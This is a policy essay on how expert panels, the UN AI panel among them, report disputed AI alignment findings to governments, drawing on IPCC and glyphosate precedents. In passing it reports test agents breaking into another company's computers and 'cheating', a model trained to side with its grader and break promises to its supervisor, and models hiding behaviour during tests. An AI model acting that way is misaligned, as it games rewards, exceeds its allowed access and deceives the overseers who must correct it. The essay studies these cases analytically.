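They go on to criticize the framing, arguing that the system worked exactly as built. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. Calling this misalignment, they say, moves the blame from the company to the model. They also dislike the panel's language. The panel members explain that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere write that agents "willingly" risked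 their reward for the benefit of the group.

The third objection is that the panel mentions civil liability as a remedy, which makes companies pay for harm they cause, but dwells on its difficulties, such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues think that liability for corporate misconduct is already a sufficient ground for action. Governments that acted on it would not have to rely on predictions of catastrophe that scientists dispute.

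Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, had made a similar complaint about the July report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares official definitions of AI:

| Definition | How it treats the people who build AI |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and people design them to operate with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and the reference to design has gone |
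| EU AI Act, 2024 | The reference to design returns, but not the one to human-defined objectives |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or designers |

Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere". Companies strengthened chatbots' habit of flattery in training, for example, and then released the product, so the habit did not develop by itself. Salvaggio's model is the IPCC, whose scientists state plainly that human activity is warming the planet and do not think this makes them less neutral.

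### How well the objections hold up

The panel had answered part of this criticism before Tucker and colleagues made it. The press release calls overlooked cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. When the members explain in the brief why they use words like "cheat", they also state that such behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. That statement appeared two months after Salvaggio's article and concedes the main point, whether or not the article prompted it.

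Misalignment and negligence can both explain the same incident. Højmark and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's training runs made a model more inclined to side with its grader. OpenAI chose the training and the grader, so it is responsible for the outcome, but it presumably did not want a model that breaks promises to its supervisor. A court needs to know who was careless, while a regulator trying to prevent the next incident also needs to know whether the same training would produce the same behaviour behind a better firewall.

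This is also a reason to be wary of restoring the OECD's 2019 definition. If the definition covers only systems that pursue human-defined objectives, it excludes a system that has learned an objective nobody chose, which is the case alignment researchers worry about most. The panel could instead add that companies design, train and release these systems, without claiming that the companies define every objective.

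Tucker and colleagues rightly warn against reading an agent's messages as a record of thoughts. But an investigator can count the messages agents sent and the agents that joined the attack without deciding whether a model has a mind, just as Højmark and colleagues could count broken promises.

The objection about remedies is more persuasive. A government does not need a theory of misalignment to penalize a company whose test software broke into another company's computers. But liability works best when the injured party can find out what happened, and in this case OpenAI held nearly all the evidence. Liability would therefore be more useful if paired with a right for investigators to see the evidence than as a replacement for technical work.

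Others criticized the panel for the opposite fault. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticizes the members for describing how a few companies control computing power and data without recommending any reform. The General Assembly's resolution had forbidden them to prescribe policy, so the objection is to the resolution.

### Undisclosed procedures and interests

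Tucker and colleagues' last objection was to the panel's opacity, which they and two others had already written about in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, find that the panel did not explain how it chose its topics or how it handled disagreements among members. The panel's report gives prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which some of its best-known members research. The critics do not doubt these members' integrity, but they argue that without a published method, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the panel's membership.

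They also see a contradiction in the panel's use of evidence. The panel warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies on developers' benchmark scores and on work close to the developers, such as the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. The doubling estimate is a weak example, because it appears to come from METR, which depends on AI companies for access but not for money. The panel could have answered the objection in a sentence or two by stating who produced each figure and on what terms.

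The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth) but gives no amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests to the UN when they apply and afterwards. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the report. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a committee review them.

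Within days of the September brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. These ties gave governments that disliked the findings an easy reason to dismiss them, although they do not make the brief wrong, and the brief is unflattering to OpenAI. Had the panel published declarations of interest, it could have raised the matter first.

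The role of UN staff is unclear for a similar reason. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, to be entrusted with supporting the panel, and preferred to draw on many agencies. The office still coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want a formal separation, along with pooled funding, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, records of the panel's deliberations and a published account of minority views.

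One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that first recommended such a panel, so the critics probably don't want it to fail. Most of these reforms would take little time. Publishing members' interests and setting a rule for handling disagreements would carry almost no risk, but keeping records of deliberation could make members speak less freely, especially those whose governments punish dissent.

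### Two reports, one panel or a conference

Before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues drew on a July 2024 expert workshop to argue for a different design. They thought no single body could do everything governments wanted. Including every country makes a report slower, and relying on peer-reviewed work excludes the newest evidence. They proposed two reports. Governments and scientists would write one together at the UN over several years, following the IPCC model and covering a wide range of subjects. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. The OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes could host the annual report.

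They advised against a scientist-led report under the UN, but the General Assembly created one a year later. They feared such a report would dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, makes a third proposal, that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should take on the task of forming a scientific consensus. Bommasani separates this task from producing evidence and synthesizing it, and argues that the *International AI Safety Report* synthesizes evidence well but that nobody is forming a consensus. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, and the conference already runs an online system through which researchers review one another's work. Like the IPCC, it would seek agreement through discussion rather than votes, and use standard terms for uncertainty where participants could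 not agree.

| Design | Who controls the text | Pace | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led UN report (Pouget and colleagues) | Scientists and governments | Several years | Governments help to shape the findings | Too slow for results about current models |
| Separate scientist-led report (Pouget and colleagues) | Independent scientists | Yearly | Technical depth | Fewer countries take part |
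| UN panel as it exists | 40 appointed experts | Yearly, with briefs between | Speed, with members from every region | Governments have no part in the content |
| NeurIPS process (Bommasani) | Conference participants | Not fixed | Very wide expertise | No role for governments, and close ties to industry |

The NeurIPS proposal depends on a narrower idea of legitimacy than Cash and colleagues use. Bommasani considers a process legitimate if the participants are scientists and any scientist can easily join. That might satisfy researchers, but a government that had no say in the questions could still object, especially if its researchers cannot get visas for the conference. AI companies also supply many of the conference's attendees, some of its leaders and much of its money. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a conference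 that depends on AI companies cannot easily hand over a question about regulating them the way a reviewer with a conflict can hand over a paper.

A consensus process would also have little to work with on reward-seeking, because the evidence that it grows comes from a single training run. A synthesis can report such a result and its limits. Researchers could more usefully seek consensus on questions that many laboratories have studied, such as whether models can tell when they are being tested.

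Pouget and colleagues want several bodies to work in parallel, while Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus. A second report is clearly useful at least for syntheses, because a minister can be more confident in a finding that two independent groups have reached. The present arrangement provides less of this benefit than it seems to, because Bengio leads both groups and their agreement may partly reflect his judgement.

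The UN panel's first year only partly supports Pouget and colleagues' forecast. As they expected, alignment gets limited space in the annual report, but the panel made up for this with a separate brief on the subject. Legitimacy is harder to judge. The United States rejected the panel, but it has also announced that it will leave the IPCC, where governments have a larger role, so giving governments a larger role in the panel might not have won its support. The developing countries that had asked for a larger role still voted for the panel, and their support may depend on whether the panel answers their questions.

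Governments could have more influence without editing the findings if they followed the ozone treaty, whose members put questions to the experts and did not change the answers. The UN panel's co-chairs already appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. At the coming review of the panel's mandate, the Assembly could give governments the right to use those sessions to request a brief on a particular question by a deadline, while the panel's 40 members kept control of the text.

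## Reporting findings that experts dispute

The UN panel's July report did not show where its members disagreed. Experts who advise governments have a reason to play down their disagreements, because opponents of regulation can cite them as proof that nobody knows anything. But officials who never hear about a dispute may misjudge the risk, and they will trust the experts less if they learn of it later. Climate scientists have worked for decades on how to report disagreement, and the IPCC has developed a standard vocabulary for it.

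### Consensus, confidence and likelihood

The vocabulary depends on keeping three ideas apart:

- Consensus is agreement among experts on a statement.
- Confidence is a judgement of how strongly the evidence, and the agreement among experts, support a finding.
- Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen.

Experts can be very confident that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a new AI model might also put the chance that it seeks reward at 50%, but with hardly any confidence. Experts can also agree that the evidence is too poor to support a number.

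Consensus can also arise either from experts reaching the same view separately or from a group settling on a statement after discussion. Separate agreement is better evidence, since members of a group may defer to a senior colleague. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, Hulme finds that observers disagree about what the panel's consensus represents. Some think it is the least that nearly all the scientists can accept, while others think it covers the full range of expert opinion.

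### The IPCC's calibrated language

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how authors should describe uncertainty. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these ratings they judge their confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings.

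Authors may add a likelihood when statistics, models or expert judgement can support a probability, and normally only if their confidence is high. The likelihood scale has seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) to "virtually certain" (at least 99%). The middle term, "about as likely as not", means a probability of 33% to 66%, and authors must not use it to mean they don't know. They must explain in the chapter how they reached each judgement, so that other scientists can check it.

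When one finding depends on another, the guidance recommends rating them separately. This would suit alignment research well, because experts might have little confidence that a particular model seeks reward, yet be quite sure of what would follow if it did.

### How readers understand the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether people understand the likelihood terms. At the University of Illinois, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the IPCC could have meant, and a best estimate. Some volunteers could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, while others never saw it. The table below gives the share of readers whose whole range fell within the IPCC's definition.

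| Term | What the IPCC means | Readers without the definitions | Readers with the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, because a reader who thought "very likely" meant 85% to 95% would fail it. But readers' best estimates were often wrong too, erring towards the middle of the scale. About half the readers gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%, even with the definitions available. Some of the sentences contained confusing double negatives, though answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

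Printing the numbers beside the words helps readers interpret them correctly. In a later international study, most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding the numerical range doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

Word choice can also affect whether readers think scientists agree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents read that a scientist had called a temperature rise either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Both groups put the probability at roughly 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". The researchers think this is because people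 often say "unlikely" to contradict someone.

These readers were members of the public, and officials who work with such reports every day may do better. But ministers are seldom specialists, and an alignment report can easily avoid the problem by using "a small probability (5% to 15%)" instead of "unlikely".

### The ice sheets in the 2007 report

Better wording cannot help if a report leaves the most uncertain part of the risk out of its main estimates. The best-known example is the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise.

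Earlier IPCC reports had included estimates of how much the West Antarctic Ice Sheet would add to the sea, according to O'Reilly (2009). Scientists then observed some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica flowing faster towards the sea, and they could not tell whether this would continue. The IPCC (2007) considered three possibilities for the end of the century:

- The faster flow continues at its recent rate. The authors used this assumption for their main projections.
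- The faster flow is temporary and fades. This would lower the projections by 0.02 metres.
- The flow keeps accelerating as the planet warms. In the authors' example, this would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the upper limit.

The authors could not assess how likely each possibility was, so they left the third out of their main range. The upper limit of that range was 0.59 metres, compared with 0.89 metres in the 2001 report, according to an article on the news site Grist. The reports covered slightly different periods, and scientists had become less certain about the ice, but an official who compared the figures could easily have concluded that the danger had fallen by a third.

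The IPCC did disclose the omission. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes the IPCC's warning that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that scientists understood the effects too poorly to give an upper bound. In its volume on impacts, published the same year, the IPCC also expressed medium confidence that partial melting of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, would raise the sea by 4 to 6 metres or more over centuries or millennia.

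In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues objected that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcome. They argued that numerical estimates then fix that outcome in policymakers' minds, although policymakers also need to know about the extremes. A letter in reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused them of making several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

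Each side has a point. The IPCC's warning was clear, and inventing an upper limit would have been worse than admitting that nobody knew it. But planners who design sea walls need a number, and they were more likely to use 0.59 metres than a caveat without one.

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) later examined the decision using interviews and IPCC documents. It concluded that new scientific findings only partly explain the decision. How the IPCC chose its authors, and how they worked together in their writing groups, also made it harder to agree on a projection. Oppenheimer was a party to the original dispute, so this conclusion is not neutral, but it rests on more evidence than either side had offered in 2007.

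The IPCC has since improved how it reports extremes. Its 2010 guidance encouraged authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects, and its 2021 report warned that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The report labelled that figure "low confidence" and kept it outside the likely range, so readers could see both the number and how little evidence supported it.

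### Do scientists err on the side of caution?

The climate scientist James Hansen thought the problem went beyond one report. Hansen (2007) described a "scientific reticence" that made experts avoid alarming statements about ice sheets. He feared that this caution, though usually a virtue in science, could "lock in future disasters".

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue more generally in *Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming finding than for a reassuring one, because they value restraint and associate dramatic claims with emotion. Accusations of alarmism add to the pressure to be cautious. If this is right, an assessment can understate a risk even when every author is honest and no government interferes.

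The argument fits how scientists usually treat errors. Researchers mostly guard against false positives, which are claims that an effect exists when it doesn't, because a mistaken discovery wastes other people's time. For a government facing a possible disaster, a false negative, which is a failure to notice a real effect, may do far more harm.

However, the IPCC has also overstated risk. In its 2007 volume on impacts, it stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound basis, which it withdrew in 2010. One such mistake does not disprove a general tendency to understate risk, but the evidence for that tendency is also selective, since it relies heavily on projections that proved too low. A fair test would compare a representative sample of projections with what happened.

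It is also unclear whether the tendency extends to alignment research. Many people enter the field because they already worry about advanced AI, which could make them too ready to believe an alarming result. Those who work for AI companies have reasons to prefer a reassuring one. Nobody can yet say which error is more common, because there are too few outcomes to compare with the predictions.

### Why alignment researchers disagree more

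Hulme cites three conditions from the philosopher Boaz Miller under which a consensus is a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the experts come from varied social backgrounds. Climate scientists have trouble meeting these conditions across all the IPCC's subjects, and alignment researchers are much further from meeting them.

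Experts mainly dispute what a laboratory result implies for products that people use. The snapshots in the reward-seeking study, for example, had no safety training. Two researchers can accept every number in the paper and still disagree about whether such training would remove the disposition or teach the model to hide it. Testing the finished product might not settle this because, as Navaie points out, a model that conceals its behaviour during tests would also pass. The range of tasks people may give a model is also practically unlimited, so no set of tests can establish how often it fails overall.

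Researchers also disagree about which studies are worth doing. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often researchers agreed with those outside their pair about which of two proposals was better. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

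| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All judgements, before discussion | 53% |
| All judgements, after discussion | 49% |
| Judgements made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 clearest comparisons, used as the final test | 77% |

Baig and colleagues estimated the last figure, 77%, to compare AI models with human experts, and the best model scored 60%. The final test included only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so 77% is not the rate at which safety researchers generally agree. On ordinary comparisons, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

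The recorded discussions help explain why. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count.

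Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience cannot represent the whole field. The proposals may also have been harder to tell apart than human ones, because a single AI model wrote them all. The researchers might also agree more about finished studies than about proposals. Still, a minister who asks one expert which alignment research to fund should expect another to answer differently.

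### Waiting for proof

If governments wait for such disputes to end, the evidence that ends them may be the harm itself. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. A government that looks only at past harm would make the same mistake with any danger that arrives suddenly.

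Casper and colleagues do not want governments to ban things based on guesses. They distinguish substantive rules, which cover what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which cover how developers go about their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a labelling rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence.

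They list 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models with government, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had adopted 14 of these at least partly by February 2025, and the UK one. They reject the objection that such measures would burden developers, since the leading companies had already promised some of the most demanding ones. They add that without a duty to keep records, a company has a reason to avoid writing down what it knows, because a court could later use the document against it.

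The people they criticize also make a reasonable case. California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the risk from very advanced AI mean little because there are no past data to check them against. Another group, including Bommasani, accepts that governments can act under uncertainty but wants strong evidence before they adopt policies that require heavy commitments.

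Experts can also lose credibility by acting on weak evidence. The Himalayan error was one statement in a very long report, yet critics used it to attack the whole IPCC, and an outside review followed. If alignment researchers persuade a government to restrict a model over a danger that turns out not to exist, officials will be slower to believe the next warning, which may be correct.

A simple rule can combine these arguments. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss that early action would avoid, *C* the cost of the measure, and *K* the cost in lost credibility if the danger turns out not to exist. Early action is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*, which means:

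*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K*)

Suppose *L* is 100 and *K* is 10. A restriction that costs 30 is then justified if *p* is above 36%, and a reporting rule that costs 1 is justified if *p* is above 10%. But a government that introduces the rule to find out whether the danger exists has not claimed that it does, so if the reports show no danger, nobody has raised a false alarm. *K* is then close to zero, and the required probability falls to about 1%.

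The numbers are invented, and a reporting rule avoids a loss only if somebody acts on the reports. But the calculation shows that Casper and colleagues and their opponents disagree less than they seem. Strong evidence matters most for costly measures and confident warnings. California's record fits this, since Newsom signed a narrower law in 2025 that mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents.

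### Five ways to report one dispute

The same calculation suggests that officials most need to know which policy choices a dispute affects. If experts' estimates of *p* run from 5% to 80%, all of them can support the reporting rule, but they will disagree about the restriction. An official who hears only that "experts are divided" cannot tell which of the two policies they disagree about.

The table shows five ways to word one disputed claim, that a model's tendency to side with its grader persists after safety training. The panel of 12 experts and their views are invented.

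| Form | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| IPCC ratings | The tendency grew during one training run (limited evidence, high agreement). It persists in released models (limited evidence, low agreement). |
| Majority and minority | Seven of 12 experts think the tendency persists in released models. Five think safety training removes most of it. |
| Range of estimates | Asked separately, the experts put the probability that the tendency persists at between 5% and 80%. Seven gave at least 60%, and five gave at most 20%. |
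| Several risk models | If safety training removes the tendency, released models will rarely break promises to please a grader. If training only teaches models to hide it, they will pass tests but may still break promises in use. |
| Conditions for a new verdict | The panel considers it possible that the tendency persists. It will withdraw this if two laboratories test released models and find no gap, using a method that detects models trained to hide one. |

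The IPCC ratings are the shortest, and they separate a study's findings from what people infer from them. But an official who reads "low agreement" can't tell from it what the experts disagree about.

A minority statement can give the reasons on both sides. The IPCC's rules allow one for its summaries, though Hulme reports that authors and governments rarely use it. Many supporters and critics of the IPCC believe its authority depends on unanimity, so any dissent looks like a defeat. Hulme notes that courts and parliaments manage without unanimity, and people accept their decisions if the procedure was fair. But the number on each side depends on who sits on the panel, so a company with a representative on every panel could ensure there was always a minority.

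Estimates are most useful if experts write them down before they talk to one another. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The panel should also publish the individual answers, because the average of the invented estimates above might be about 45%, a figure that none of the 12 experts believes. As Narayanan and Kapoor complained, a precise number can also give a guess more authority than it deserves.

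Separate risk models show where a disagreement begins. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two approaches. One describes a path from an AI system to a particular harm and estimates the probability and size of that harm. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which new evidence about one event changes the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which methods are the state of the art, although the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods for modelling risk. Nobody can list most of the ways a system that people use for almost anything might fail, as engineers can for a nuclear reactor. Until that changes, a panel is safer publishing the results of two models than choosing one, as long as it explains which assumption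 makes them differ. The IPCC did this well when it presented three possibilities for the ice sheets, but its main range reflected only one of them.

For alignment, a panel probably does best to state which results would change its verdict, because the evidence changes so quickly. Experts who disagree about the answer may still agree on which experiment would settle it, and a government can then pay for that experiment. Stating the conditions in advance also lets the panel change its mind without seeming to have blundered. If only the developer can provide the model, it could preserve a convenient verdict by refusing the test. The panel should therefore state in advance what it will conclude from a refusal.

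## Advising governments without advocating a policy

Once experts have explained a finding and the disputes around it, ministers often ask them what the government should do. An expert who answers may look like a campaigner, and officials who dislike the answer may stop trusting the finding. But refusing to answer may be little help. The IPCC and the UN's AI panel both compromise by making their reports relevant to policy without prescribing it.

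### Pielke's four roles

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., describes four roles for experts. According to a review in American Scientist, the roles rest partly on two views of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, experts use their knowledge to advocate for an interest group. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts explain the options and leave officials to choose. The roles also differ in whether experts only supply facts or engage with the policy choices. The table applies each role to the reward-seeking study.

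| Role | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research and stays out of its use | Posts the paper and starts the next experiment |
| Science arbiter | Answers officials' factual questions | Tells a minister how the test scored models trained to cheat |
| Issue advocate | Narrows the choice, often to one option | Urges the minister to require audits |
| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Clarifies the options, or adds to them | Compares audits, a replication, compulsory publication and waiting |

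In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists the available trips without telling customers which to take. Pielke considers advocacy a normal part of democracy but objects to "stealth issue advocates", who present their own preference as though the science required it. Experts who call themselves science communicators without choosing a role easily end up doing this.

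Pielke thinks an individual can rarely act as arbiter or broker on a contested subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. Committees do both jobs better. The right role also depends on the problem. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so an expert who knows its path can simply tell people where to shelter. On abortion, people disagree about values, and more information will not settle what a government should do.

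### Values in the question

The rule against prescribing policy seems to assume that experts can finish the factual work before anyone makes a value judgement. Jasanoff's research on regulatory committees had already cast doubt on this, since insisting on cleanly separating the two made policymaking harder. Choosing the question already involves values, because a panel that asks how to prevent a loss of control over AI will examine different evidence from one that asks how poorer countries can benefit from it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue?* that research on existential risk directs attention to the worst possible consequences. They want regulators to look instead at how society uses AI, but that question is no more neutral.

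Values also affect which options an honest broker lists. A panel that compares three kinds of audit and never mentions a ban makes a ban less likely, even if it recommends none of the audits.

4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* favors the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea that all analysis serves some people's interests, so analysts should admit whose interests they serve and still help others solve the shared problem. Pielke also accepts that neutral language can hide a preference. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis.

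The rule therefore does not keep values out of an assessment, but it still helps decide who is responsible for what. Voters can remove a minister who chooses badly, but not a panel of scientists. Experts can also reduce their influence by letting governments choose the questions, as the ozone panels did, and by explaining which options they left out.

### The cancer agency and glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, follows the rule more strictly than most bodies. Its experts judge whether something can cause cancer (the hazard), but not how likely it is to do so at the exposures people actually have (the risk), and IARC leaves regulation to governments. It puts processed meat in the same category as tobacco smoking because the evidence for both is strong, although smoking is far more dangerous.

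In March 2015, 17 experts from 11 countries met at IARC's headquarters in Lyon to review several pesticides. One was glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller and the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup. They found limited evidence from studies of people, mainly farm workers, that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. They judged the evidence from animals sufficient, and found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA. They classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Other bodies soon reached different conclusions:

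| Body | Date | Conclusion on glyphosate |
|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority | November 2015 | Unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans |
| UN expert meeting on pesticide residues | May 2016 | Unlikely to pose a cancer risk to humans through diet |
| European Chemicals Agency | March 2017 | The evidence does not justify classifying it as a carcinogen |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | December 2017 | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |

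The distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the disagreement, although it is often given as the whole explanation. IARC assessed the hazard, while the UN meeting assessed the risk from the small amounts in food. The two European agencies also assessed the hazard, so they had a real scientific disagreement with IARC. It arose partly because they used manufacturers' unpublished studies, which IARC's rules exclude, and gave less weight to the tumours in animals. IARC also considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients.

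### How the verdict became a policy

IARC had recommended no policy, but a California law gave its finding on glyphosate legal consequences. The state must list chemicals that IARC identifies as causing cancer in people or animals, and businesses must then warn their customers. California listed glyphosate in 2017. A federal judge blocked the warnings the next year, and in 2023 an appeals court agreed that the state could not force companies to print such a disputed claim.

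People with cancer also sued Monsanto, and their lawyers relied heavily on the finding. In 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which later rulings cut to about $20 million. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of the claims. Jurors also saw internal documents about how Monsanto had tried to influence the science, so the finding was not the only reason for these losses. In Europe, more than a million people signed a petition for a ban. EU governments struggled to agree and renewed glyphosate's approval for only five years in 2017, but for ten in 2023.

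Critics treated the scientists as campaigners too. Reuters reported in 2017 that the chair of the IARC group had known of unpublished data from a large study of American farmers that showed no link with cancer. IARC's rules did not allow the group to use the data. Soon after the finding, an adviser to the group took paid work from law firms suing Monsanto. Monsanto had planned a public campaign against the finding before the experts met.

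Some of this would have happened no matter how carefully IARC had worded its verdict, because a lot of money depended on it. But California's law made it worse by attaching a consequence to a category that describes only the strength of the evidence.

*Institutional Design for Socially Robust Knowledge* (Guston) describes how the US Congress had learned this from saccharin, an artificial sweetener. A 1958 law banned any carcinogen from food, whatever the dose. When a Canadian study found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban in April 1977. The public objected to losing the last sugar substitute on the market, so Congress suspended the ban and required warning labels instead.

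A year later Congress ordered a regular government report on substances that cause cancer. Committees of experts review the published studies and vote on whether to list each substance, but their votes are only recommendations. The director of the National Toxicology Program and the health secretary are responsible for the list. Guston argues that this gives officials real authority, because the committees sometimes disagree and someone must choose between them. He also prefers votes to consensus, because a split vote shows officials that the experts disagree.

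A law on alignment could repeat the mistake of 1958. In the reward-seeking study, even the unmodified comparison models favoured the grader to some degree. If a law banned any model that sought reward at all, evaluators who reported such a gap would in effect be banning the model. They might then hesitate to report small gaps, and companies would have more reason to keep evaluators out. A law could instead require developers to report the gap and let a regulator decide how to respond.

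### Shared funders, staff and beliefs

Several of the intermediaries that carry alignment research into policy have roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and time can do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies how this community maintains itself by examining four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

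Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path in which a student worried about AI joins a reading group, finds the online forums and takes a job at an AI company, while still reading safety papers on the same forums. Others go into universities and policy organizations. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other, which makes moral convictions hard to separate from factual claims. A minister who hears the same opinion from a think tank, an evaluator and a professor may therefore count it three times, even though all three learned it in the same place.

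Views within the AI safety community vary. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. The safety researchers who scored research proposals for *TASTE* also often disagreed. However, people who disagree about how AI might cause a disaster can still all believe that one is likely enough to spend a career trying to prevent, and a minister may want to hear from someone who doubts that. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, AI safety researchers avoided academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths.

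They also share funders. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The foundation also funds Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Some of the money for examining these companies would then depend on how highly investors value them.

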